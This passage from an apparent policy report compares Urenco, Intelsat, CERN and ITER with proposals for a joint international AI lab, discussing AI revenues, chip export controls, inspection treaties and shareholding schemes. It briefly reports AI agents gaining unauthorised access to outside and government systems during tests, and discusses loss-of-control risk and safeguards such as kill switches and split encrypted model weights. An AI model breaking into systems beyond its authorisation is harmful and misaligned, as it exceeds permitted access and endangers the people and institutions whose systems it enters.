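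We can't be sure that cooperation made this theft possible. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor, and the Netherlands had a centrifuge programme before the treaty, so a purely national project could have hired the same firm. But pooling knowledge raises the potential damage, because a leak in one country can also reveal what its partners have learned.

The theft also did little harm to the three governments themselves. Pakistan did not compete with Urenco for customers, and none of the countries that bought from Khan's network was a member. The people most at risk lived near the new nuclear powers. Members of a joint project may therefore spend less on security than would be best for the world, even if the amount is sensible given their own interests. The partnership survived the theft and later took on new partners.

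### Black boxes for later partners

Those partners received less than the founders had. In 1992 the three governments agreed with the United States on a joint enrichment plant on American soil. The text, *Vertrag von Washington* (2012), sets up a framework for a venture that would use the process developed in the three countries. After long delays, a plant opened in New Mexico in 2010. France came next with the *Treaty of Cardiff* (2005), which took effect in July 2006, according to the Laka library's record. It allowed the French company Areva to enrich uranium with Urenco's centrifuges and covered a joint business to develop and make them.

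Both are black-box arrangements, in which the manufacturer delivers and installs the centrifuges and the plant's operators don't learn how to build them. France got more than the United States, since Areva became part-owner of the manufacturer and the French government joined the other three in supervising the technology. But Areva's plant operators still work with sealed machines.

The United States and France already had nuclear weapons and other ways to enrich uranium, so the black boxes can't have been meant mainly to keep them from getting a bomb. The boxes protected a commercial advantage and limited the number of people who could repeat what Khan did. They also show how a project can grow without sharing all its knowledge with every participant. However, the American arrangement is poor evidence that states will share a high-stakes technology, because the United States could use the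 machines but didn't receive the knowledge that made them valuable.

### Conditions the two cases share

Intelsat and Urenco both began with a small group of friendly countries. Urenco had three founders. Nineteen countries negotiated Intelsat's first agreement, but the Europeans bargained as a bloc, and the United States kept the talks out of the United Nations, where it expected the Soviet Union to cause delays. Both organisations later admitted other countries on less favourable terms. Intelsat limited the newcomers' votes, and Urenco let them use its technology only as "black boxes", without access to how it worked.

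Members also agreed at the start on who would get what. Urenco's founders had equal shares, and Intelsat's had shares that depended on expected use. Both groups wrote contracts covering their commercial interests, whereas CERN's founders tried to remove such interests from the project. Disputes still arose, but Europeans who disliked Comsat's purchasing could point to a quota, a rule on tenders and a date for renegotiation.

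In each case, the strongest member needed something from the others. The United States needed ground stations, traffic and political support for its satellites. Urenco had no comparable leader, and no partner was far enough ahead to expect to do better alone. This dependence is probably the most important condition, because it explains why a government would accept the other terms. It also explains why such a partnership may not last. When cables and private satellites gave Americans other ways to make international calls, their government stopped supporting Intelsat in its original form.

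Finally, both projects protected some of their knowledge. Intelsat left rockets and military satellites to national governments, while Urenco's founders shared their secrets with each other and kept them from everyone else. Intelsat's method is safer, but it works only if members can separate the sensitive technology from what they want to share. Urenco's founders could not do that, because the centrifuge they wanted to share was itself the sensitive technology.

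These conditions do not guarantee success. ELDO had only seven members, all friendly, and a clear division of work, but it never put a satellite into orbit. Two successful projects are also too few to show which conditions are essential. They do show that governments have shared valuable and, in Urenco's case, dangerous technology when each expected to gain more from working together than alone.

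## How do the stakes in frontier AI compare?

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands shared their centrifuges partly because none was far enough ahead to expect to do better alone. The United States may well expect to do better alone in frontier AI. Its companies already earn large sums from it, and its armed forces want to use it. Frontier AI also differs from colliders and early fusion research in how easily others can copy it, who owns it and how soon people can use it.

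### Revenue and investment

The best figures come from Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, because it had to disclose its finances before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives its revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Auditors check the annual figures in such filings, but usually not the part-year ones.

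OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has not published comparable accounts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) relies on an anonymous source for OpenAI's third-quarter revenue and warns that the two companies have calculated revenue differently. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* cites a press report that OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion that quarter. Unaudited figures like these can be badly wrong. In October, The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) corrected an earlier figure of $70 billion for OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year).

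AI companies sell the results of their research, whereas companies earn money from CERN by supplying its magnets and buildings, and nobody sells its physics findings. This difference holds even if OpenAI's figures are too high.

AI developers also spend far more. The amounts below are for the first half of 2026:

| | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $8.9 billion | One company's cost of computing and infrastructure |
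| CERN | About 0.6 billion Swiss francs | Half of the member states' contributions for the year, without what other institutions pay for detectors |
| ITER | About $0.5 billion | An average, from a total of about $25 billion spread over 2010 to 2034 |

A Swiss franc is worth somewhat more than a dollar, so Anthropic's computing cost more than ten times as much as CERN's members contributed. The ITER figure is rough because members pay mostly in components and estimates of the total differ widely. If the total were $50 billion, close to the American-based figure that McCray cites, the ITER figure would rise to about $1 billion.

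The table overstates the gap in research spending because some of Anthropic's computing goes to serving customers, most of whom it charges by usage. But Anthropic is only one of several developers, and it plans to spend much more. The Tech Portal reports that the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

### Military and cyber value

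CERN refuses to work for armed forces, whereas AI developers negotiate with them over terms. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon over agreements on military use. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) says the company listed a continuing legal fight with the Pentagon among the risks to its investors. These disputes suggest that the Pentagon thinks the technology is worth having, but they don't show how much advantage it would bring in a war.

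The value of AI for breaking into computers is easier to demonstrate. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into an Australian government portal and several US government sites. The models could already do this without anyone first having to turn a scientific discovery into a weapon.

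Larger claims about military power are less certain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a worry that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would weaken the enemy's nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such attempts even if the attacker had AI far more capable than people. But governments act on what they expect from AI, and the US government expects a great deal. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

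### How easily others can copy it

Anyone can read CERN's results, but a country that wants its own collider has to build one. Similarly, after Khan stole Urenco's centrifuge designs, Pakistan still had to build the centrifuges. A trained AI model is a set of numbers stored on computers, so a thief who copies it gets a working system without paying to train it. A joint AI lab would therefore have at least as much reason to fear leaks as Urenco.

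Although a frontier AI model is easy to copy once it leaks, its developer can easily profit from it until then. Developers usually keep the model on their own or a partner's computers and charge customers to use it without giving them a copy. This largely avoids the problem Arrow described, in which a seller of information may lose its monopoly to the first buyer.

The ideas behind the models are harder to protect. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies got through the security of the wartime American bomb project. He argues that key ideas in AI would leak at a similar rate even with security that strict, leaving rival teams close behind. If he is right, a sole owner may not remain one for long, so a leader gives up less by sharing than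 it might think.

Advanced chips are much harder to copy than ideas. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making them. He has an interest in saying so, but American restrictions on chips make sense only if China can't easily replace them. So a government that wants to keep its lead in AI can concentrate on the hardware.

### Who owns it

Governments own CERN and ITER, but private companies own most of the leading AI models. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. An independent trust elects a majority of the directors. Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion, and Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.5 trillion in total at the listing price. To bring such a company into a joint project, a government would have to buy it, compel it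 to take part or offer it a good enough deal, whereas Britain already owned the centrifuges it brought into Urenco.

Private ownership can be compatible with international cooperation. Comsat, a private company, managed Intelsat for years. But Congress created Comsat for that purpose and the company had no existing business to protect, whereas AI developers already have products, investors and plans of their own.

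Governments outside the United States and China also have less to contribute. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) estimates that Europe hosts only 5 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure and that its AI companies are 6 to 12 months behind the best. CERN's early members differed in size, but the largest could not have dominated the others in this way.

### Time from research to use

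Anthropic was founded in 2021 and had billions of dollars in revenue within four years. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the twelve months to September 2026, up from just over 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. These customers included more than half of the Fortune 500. By contrast, ITER's members signed their agreement in 2006 and expect to start experiments in 2034.

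The technology has also improved quickly. Negele and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-3 struggled to multiply three-digit numbers in 2020. Five years later, the best models performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Negele and colleagues think AI could match people at most economically useful mental work between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier. They stress that this forecast is uncertain, but a government that accepts it could expect such systems at about the time ITER starts its main experiments.

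On all five points, frontier AI gives its owners more reason to keep it to themselves than particle physics does, so step 4 of the low-stakes argument, that frontier AI offers great military and commercial advantage, is well supported. Rivals may still be able to cooperate on AI, because some of the same facts also give them reasons to do so.

### Will rising costs force developers to pool?

In the 1960s, physicists expected continents to share an accelerator once it became too expensive for any one of them to build alone. AI could also become too expensive to build alone. Anthropic's commitments are about 27 times its revenue for the first nine months of 2026, although it has years to meet most of them.

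So far private investors have been willing to pay for frontier AI. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public and $26 billion from six companies, including the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. These investors already share the cost, but they expect a return and have no reason to include foreign governments. Moran also reports that investors are increasingly worried about spending and weaker demand. If investors lose confidence, developers might ask governments for money, but they might also merge or build smaller systems.

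Countries that are behind have a stronger financial reason to cooperate. No European government has computing resources close to those of the leading American companies, so several might gain by buying computing power together. France and Italy were in a similar position in 1958, when they were behind Britain in fusion. A joint project could help its members catch up, but the leaders would have no financial reason to join.

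### A danger that rivals share

Colliders posed no common danger for governments to avoid. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would create three dangers: a rival might win, the race might lead to war, and people might lose control of systems far more intelligent than they are. Fear of losing to a rival is a reason to race harder. But loss of control would also harm the winner, so both sides would have a reason to slow down or work together to prevent it.

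Some industry leaders accept this argument. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay urging developers everywhere to slow down. He thinks one or two extra years for safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster. A slowdown could also help protect a leading company from its competitors, but it would delay that company's own products.

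The two governments seem less alarmed. Chinese President Xi Jinping told US President Donald Trump in November that their countries should cooperate to keep AI under human control. On the same day, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but added that "we have to be very careful" with its bad elements, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Even governments that take the danger seriously may each hope that others will bear the burden, as many did with smallpox.

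Nuclear history suggests that timing matters as well. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. In a study reviewed by Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They think the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible later because each superpower was by then vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share an understanding of what would make it stable and why restraint would benefit them all.

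### Research with little market value

Some AI research resembles CERN's work more than most AI research does. For example, two governments that agreed to limit the training of very large models would each need a way to check that the other was complying. Few customers would pay for such a method, and both governments would benefit if it worked. If low stakes explain cooperation at CERN and ITER, this kind of research should be easier to share.

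Research on preventing misuse can even reduce revenue. Nolan reports that Anthropic estimated 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were violating its usage policies. Detecting such customers more effectively would make the public safer but might reduce the company's sales, so developers may do less of this research than the public would want.

Other safety research improves products. A firm that lets an AI agent edit its software wants the agent to follow instructions and not delete anything important, so methods that make agents more obedient are commercially valuable, and a developer may want to keep them secret. They can also speed up the race. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety sometimes increases overall risk, because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner.

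Safety research can also reveal secrets. Hatz reviews another study, in which Jeffrey Ding examined American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that more complex technology required closer technical cooperation and more trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. A general method for testing AI models might be easy to share, but engineers who help a rival secure a particular model may have to learn how it works.

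### What governments and companies had done by late 2026

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can also apply to chips already in a foreign data centre if the centre begins to offer such access. These customers only rent computing power, so the restriction covers even black-box use. But Chinese companies can still buy Nvidia's less advanced H200 chip with a licence, although Bessent says they have ordered few.

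The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. In September they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the Americans call the technology "super intelligence". Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

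Companies have mostly made statements. When Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident in their safety (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is more sceptical. He concludes from the company's filing that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow the general pace of development only if the whole industry does (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Amodei's promise and Mowshowitz's conclusion can both be true, because a company can delay one unsafe model without agreeing to fall behind its competitors.

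| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| US restrictions on chips and remote computing | Binding law for exporters and data centres, though the Commerce Department is accepting comments until January 2027 |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Announced by both governments, with details of the channel still unsettled in mid-November |
| Human involvement in military decisions | A political agreement, as Bessent described it |
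| Amodei's call for the industry to slow down | A proposal |
| Anthropic's promise to pace its own systems | A public statement, which the company could change |

The only legally binding step in the table restricts sharing. The US–China measures might help prevent an accident or a misunderstanding, but neither government has offered the other its models, chips or unpublished research.

### Would a leader ever share?

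People who think leaders will not share can cite the American government's statements and actions. Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and at the Shenzhen summit he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended developing AI as capable as people through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. A government that sees AI as a contest has little reason to accept an equal partnership with its rival.

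But the lead may not last. If Ord is right about leaks, rivals could stay close, and Xi is encouraging countries to develop AI openly and share it. Near-equal rivals have more reason to share, but in the earlier example of a race, even equal rivals stopped sharing once the prize was at least five times the cost. Governments may think the prize is far larger than that if they believe the first country to develop superintelligence could dominate the world.

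Rivals also can't easily tell when they are equal. Rendall and colleagues point out that a government can't count AI capabilities as it counts missiles, so each side may think it is ahead. Close competition could also make both sides careless, and Stafford and colleagues consider closely matched rivals particularly dangerous. A near-equal race would therefore increase the same danger that gives both sides a reason to stop.

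Fear of loss of control is therefore a more promising reason for the leaders to cooperate than equality alone. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence, so the United States may still be able to avoid provoking such a race. But a common danger does not necessarily lead governments to do research together. When the superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, they kept their own weapons and laboratories.

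## What follows for a joint AI lab?

Whether high stakes rule out a "CERN for AI" depends on what the lab would do. People use the name both for a lab that writes safety tests and for one that builds the world's most capable system, though the first needs much less from its members. RAND proposes to assess each of its five concepts with Porter's five forces, a business strategy tool that covers existing rivals, new entrants, substitutes, and the bargaining power of suppliers and customers. The tool suits the subject because a joint lab would have to deal with companies. If the lab borrowed models from OpenAI or Google, for example, its suppliers might also be its rivals.

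The blog post *A CERN for AI is a distraction* complains of the same confusion. The author's reply to a reader, written with the help of the AI model Claude, cites a Simon Institute count of 14 proposals and three existing projects under the label "CERN for AI". They include a public alternative to commercial labs, an institute that tests models, a way to make Europe competitive in computing, and a joint project to build frontier models. The count is second-hand, but examples of all four kinds are easy to find.

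### A laboratory for safety research

In an essay for Chatham House, a foreign-affairs institute in London, Elliot Jones considers a lab that would study AI safety and leave others to build the models. Its supporters expect it to supply what profit-seeking companies may neglect, such as benchmarks of model robustness, auditing tools, and datasets for detecting harmful biases. Almost any country could join. Members would pay into a common budget and send researchers, and if the lab published its results, they would have no profits to divide. Frazier thought governments might share more with a body with such a narrow mission.

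CERN is a good precedent for the governments' side of this arrangement, but not for the companies' side. CERN's members own their accelerator, whereas a safety lab would probably not own the most capable models. Jones writes that it would need privileged access to those models, their training data and other details of their design. Companies want to keep much of this to themselves, and their promises to give outside researchers access are voluntary. So the companies that the research depends on can have a lot at stake even when governments have little.

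Governments could require companies to share what the lab needs, as they already require aerospace firms to share safety information. But most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, so even a lab with a hundred member countries would still depend on those two governments to pass such laws.

Black-box access would avoid part of the problem, because researchers can question a model without receiving a copy. Jones warns that some evaluations may require a copy, and that sharing one could harm the developer's business and spread the model before anyone has tested it properly. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, may not need the latest models. The lab could study older or freely available ones, though its findings might not hold for newer models.

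Safety research can also be dual-use. A test of how well a model breaks into computers helps a developer make the model safer, but it gives someone building a hacking tool a way to measure progress. A detailed report on a model's weaknesses would help attackers too. The lab therefore couldn't adopt CERN's rule of publishing everything. It could publish its general methods and keep dangerous findings secret, but then it would need security rules more like Urenco's, even if nobody could sell its research.

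Jones also worries that researchers who move to a separate lab may lose sight of what commercial developers are doing, and that companies with far more money and expertise may come to dominate the lab. He thinks CERN's broad membership and equal votes offer some protection. CERN Courier's *New CERNs for a fractured world* also lists capture by multinational companies among the problems that new institutions like CERN must deal with. Equal votes stop one government from dominating the others, but they do little to protect the lab from a company that can refuse to lend its model.

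### A European public lab

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a much more ambitious lab. The lab would do basic research on reliability, but also turn promising methods into advanced systems, develop applications and work on hardware. Its first members would be the states of the European Union and the European Economic Area, along with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The plan would cost €30–35 billion over three years. Its annual cost would be about eight times what CERN's members contribute each year.

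The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* suggests paying members dividends from models that the lab brings to market, as well as giving participating companies and countries access to its data and research. Later members might join on more limited terms to protect sensitive technology.

This lab would have high commercial stakes by design, so CERN is a poor precedent for it despite the name. Urenco is a better precedent, because European governments again depend on American suppliers and none can expect to do better alone. But Urenco had only three founders, and each had already made progress with centrifuges. A lab with thirty members, most of which have no leading AI company, might find it harder to agree on what each member deserves. ESRO had only ten members and still faced threats to leave over shares of contracts.

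The European Commission's own plans are less concentrated. In February 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she wanted to repeat CERN's success and announced a network of "gigafactories", very large data centres for AI. Tiền Phong's *7 siêu nhà máy AI trị giá hơn 30 tỷ euro* reports that the Commission began selecting their builders in July 2026. The Commission wants up to 10 billion euros from the EU and national governments and at least 20 billion from companies. So far it can commit only about 1 billion, because the rest of its share depends on an EU budget that member states are still negotiating.

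The rules for the gigafactories address two old disputes, over what each country gets for its money and over where to build. The EU and the participating states will receive computing time in proportion to what they pay, which is a kind of fair return. Ten countries want to host a centre, and the Commission has raised the planned number from four or five to as many as seven, so more bids will succeed than in the contest for CERN's 300 GeV accelerator. But the governments will share only machines and don't have to do research together, and France has indicated that it would rather develop its site alone.

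Spreading the machines across Europe makes it harder to train one very large model. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), in *Pooling Europe's compute*, see promise in distributed training, where data centres in different places train the same model. They want governments to harmonise permits and clarify how data-protection rules apply when training data crosses a border. If the method works well enough, a joint project might not need to choose a single site.

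According to AI Central's *Sovereign Compute*, in June 2026 the Commission also gave a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn up to 2.5 per cent of the capacity of Europe's shared supercomputers for a year. The consortium must use it to build an open-source model that covers all 24 official EU languages. Since anyone will be able to use the model, members have little to fight over, but a company that hoped to profit from a frontier model would not accept those terms. A separate scheme for scientists relies on donations, and The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* reports pledges from Nvidia, Google DeepMind and Mistral, among others.

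The project most like CERN began on 2 December 2026, when France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit lab that will recruit its own researchers. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, the lab plans to work on subjects that need more resources than a university team has and are too far from the market for many investors. These include models that predict how a physical scene will change, and tools to speed up scientific research. This is roughly the choice CERN's founders made when they preferred accelerators to reactors.

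EFAI is also small. Private partners have pledged 800 million euros over five years, partly as computing time and engineering support. The seven governments are considering contributing 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 processors running continuously. Petropoulos and colleagues noted in early 2025 that private developers were already building clusters of more than 100,000 AI chips. EFAI could still make a discovery that larger developers missed, but it won't catch up with them by using the same methods with fewer chips.

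*The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion article in Science|Business, argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of CERN, which rests on a binding treaty. It also challenges the low-stakes explanation by claiming that CERN's founders wanted to master nuclear physics and atomic technology because Europe could not otherwise be independent. That may well have been why governments paid, but it doesn't explain what they agreed to share, since they kept reactors and weapons out of the laboratory.

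### Switzerland's uncertain place

Switzerland, which hosts CERN, may be excluded from a European "CERN for AI". A Commission spokeswoman told Swissinfo in 2025 that the initiative was normally for EU countries and that the reference to CERN was symbolic (*Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*). Andrea Rizzoli, who directs an AI institute in Lugano, pointed out that the EU already excludes non-members from projects in strategic fields such as cybersecurity. But Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations told SRF that a larger group would be more successful and that Switzerland was still in contention (*Schweiz riskiert Ausschluss aus dem «Cern für KI»*).

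Switzerland is not one of EFAI's seven founders, although a researcher from ETH Zurich sits on its advisory committee in a personal capacity. This is only weak evidence that strategic value narrows membership, because 20 EU countries aren't founders either, and the consortium is supposed to admit more states. Switzerland's difficulties also come partly from its unsettled relations with the EU. The rule Rizzoli mentions is better evidence, because it lets Swiss researchers work with the EU on some subjects but not on those the EU considers strategic.

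### Brundage's four steps

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, wants companies and countries to merge their frontier work into one civilian project. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, puts the steps in an order that postpones the most sensitive sharing:

1. The members design and build highly secure chips and data centres.
2. They work together on safety and agree on how to make AI more capable without losing control of it.
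3. They combine computing power, engineers and secret methods to build systems far more capable than people.
4. They distribute the benefits around the world, mostly through weaker versions of the best system.

The first step is security, because thieves could otherwise steal whatever the members built. In the second step, rival companies would test each other's models, which they rarely do now beyond trying the public versions. They would not have to share the knowledge that keeps them ahead until the third step, and Brundage suggests dividing those secrets among different teams so that one leak would not reveal everything.

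Brundage would like the United States to lead the project, and Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand to join early, along with countries that are important in making chips, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. He thinks the project can't postpone the question of China for long. He leaves open how companies would earn money from what they contribute, which is a serious gap. Urenco and ITER settled such questions in their treaties, and a company's investors are unlikely to agree to the third step before they know the answer.

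His main reply to the low-stakes argument is that AI's high stakes are the reason to cooperate. A project far ahead of everyone else could take time over safety that closely matched competitors don't have. Governments could also spend less on military AI if their rivals' capabilities shrank as a share of the world's. Companies might prefer to join because the alternative could be strict regulation or nationalisation. He thinks the biggest obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan.

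Brundage recommends starting with conditional promises that take effect only when enough others have made them, and with small exchanges that grow. One company might contribute 1 per cent of its computing power, another would match it, and the first would then raise its share to 3 per cent. CERN's founders also began with a cheap provisional agreement, and it worked. But at CERN each small step led to another project with low stakes, whereas Brundage's steps lead to the part of AI that companies and governments most want to control.

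In the earlier example, a partner that cheated gained 13 at once and lost 2 in each later project. Suppose the partners split one project into 20 equal rounds. A partner that cheats in the first round gains 0.65 and loses 0.1 in each of the other 19, a total loss of 1.9, so both have reason to start honestly. But once only six rounds are left, a cheater loses at most 0.6 later, so cheating is worthwhile again. Partners who expect this may stop cooperating even sooner. In Brundage's plan, the last rounds would also be the most valuable, which would increase the temptation to cheat.

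He admits he doesn't know what to do about military use. He prefers a civilian project but would consider allowing defensive work. CERN can exclude weapons research because its physicists don't need it. An AI lab could turn away soldiers and weapons projects too, but a model good enough to run a company's computer systems would also be useful to an army.

Brundage accepts that his plan might fail as the Baruch Plan did, but he sees two differences. The first is that private companies developed frontier AI, while governments developed the bomb. The second is that AI depends on a very concentrated supply chain. For example, only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine that advanced chip factories need. The supply chain is the stronger point, since it gives the Netherlands something to bargain with. Private development may make a merger harder, because governments don't own the companies.

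### An "Intelsat for AGI"

Will MacAskill, who co-wrote the study of Intelsat as a model for AI, has since drafted a treaty for a similar project. He presents it in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) as a work in progress that is "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and most of the others are important to chipmaking. He leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip industry, to make China more likely to join later.

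The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that had agreed not to train their own frontier models. The project would sell the remaining 23 per cent to other governments, companies and individuals, but only governments could vote. Shareholders would earn a return.

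| | Intelsat in 1964 | "Intelsat for AGI" |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61% | 52% |
| Further votes needed for major decisions | 12.5 | About 14.7 if every share votes, and six of the nine founders must agree |
| Who does the technical work | Comsat | One or more AI companies under contract |
| Separate projects | Members aimed for a single system, but later won the right to set up others | Members must stop training frontier models elsewhere |
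| Permanent terms | Committee recommends them by the start of 1969 | Within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner |

The United States could decide ordinary matters alone. For major decisions, such as whether to release a model, it would need the support of five other founders, so any four could block a decision. Half the data centres would be in the United States, but leaders from every founding country could use switches to shut the data centres down. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt it.

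These safeguards address a problem that Intelsat hardly had. If the United States had left Intelsat, the other members would have lost part of a telephone network, but a joint lab's other members might have no means of bargaining left if it seized an AI system more capable than any person. MacAskill recommends encryption only if it is technically feasible, and a switch is useful only if a foreign leader notices the seizure in time. Splitting up a stored model is also easier than protecting one in daily use, because the computers running a model need access to all of it.

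MacAskill thinks the United States would join because it would get a monopoly that it largely controlled. Its partners would share the cost, provide talented people and secure its supply of chips. They could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment or start their own project. He grants that many of these threats seem unlikely now, but he expects governments to behave very differently if they believe AGI is close and that they could lose all power once another country has it.

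Intelsat is a precedent for a leader that accepts partners and keeps most of the control. It is weaker evidence about AI because extra members made the satellite network more valuable, but in AI they could reduce the leader's advantage. MacAskill also asks members to stop all separate frontier work, whereas Intelsat's members could keep their own military satellites. Urenco's treaty has a rule closer to MacAskill's, but Urenco had no dominant member.

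Some company leaders say they would support a version of this cooperation. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has used the phrase "CERN for AI". At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company agreed to one. "I think so," he replied, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He added that he had always hoped for scientific collaboration as AGI approached. A company that supports a pause only if every other company agrees does not have to act until they all have.

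### Inspection instead of a joint lab

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that the kind of lab Europe is likely to build would do little for safety, and that a merger of the leading companies would help but won't happen. It concludes that the world needs enforcement more than research, so governments should agree on "red lines", things that nobody may do with AI. They should then set up inspectors like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons.

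An inspection treaty would work only if both the United States and China joined. Members would give up some freedom and admit inspectors to their data centres, but each could keep its models and its profits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes the aim as assurance that nobody is training unsafe frontier models in secret. Inspectors would inevitably learn something about how a developer works, so the treaty would need strict rules on what information they could take away. With those rules, companies would still keep more of their secrets than they would in a joint lab.

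Nuclear history supports inspection more than a shared frontier lab, because the superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons without sharing their laboratories. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their bombs, and Pakistan, where Khan took his stolen designs, never joined it. An AI treaty that exempted the leading countries would leave most of the danger uncontrolled. Inspection also requires mutual restraint, the kind of cooperation that Barrett found hard to enforce.

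Control over chips could make enforcement easier. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes an inspection agency that would let countries import large numbers of chips only if they made verifiable promises about their use. The agency would also supervise a single joint facility for training frontier models. An import ban could work against a country that buys its chips abroad, but it would do little to restrain the United States, whose companies design the most advanced chips and whose government already controls their export.

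The post also argues that agreement should come before institutions. The EU passed its AI Act before defining every technical threshold, and governments strengthened their controls on ozone-destroying chemicals after signing the first treaty. Hassabis and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have called for something like the IAEA, and Amodei has called for red lines with enforcement. These proposals have more support than any plan to merge their companies has received, though asking for rules that don't exist yet requires little of them.

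### Buying shares in AI companies

A government that mainly wants part of the profits could buy shares in AI companies. It would not need to choose a site or divide contracts, the companies would keep their secrets, and every shareholder would receive the same return per share. But one per cent of Anthropic cost about $15 billion at the listing price, roughly ten times the combined annual contributions of CERN's members. Such a stake would also give the government little control over Anthropic, because the founders' company holds a majority of the votes on most matters.

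France's deal with Urenco is the closest precedent, because Areva became part-owner of the centrifuge manufacturer while Areva's plant operators still worked with sealed machines. But the French government also gained a role in supervising the technology, which an ordinary shareholder doesn't get. The United States could block a large foreign purchase on security grounds, so even this limited sharing would need its consent.

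Under MacAskill's plan, countries would receive shares in return for restraint. Those in good standing would split 10 per cent of the shares, half of it equally and half by population. If the project were worth as much as Anthropic was at its listing and about 190 countries qualified, each would get roughly $400 million from the equal half. China would get about $13 billion more from the half divided by population. These sums might persuade a small country that had no prospect of building a frontier model, but they are very little to offer China for giving up its own AI programme.

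### Would low-stakes work matter?

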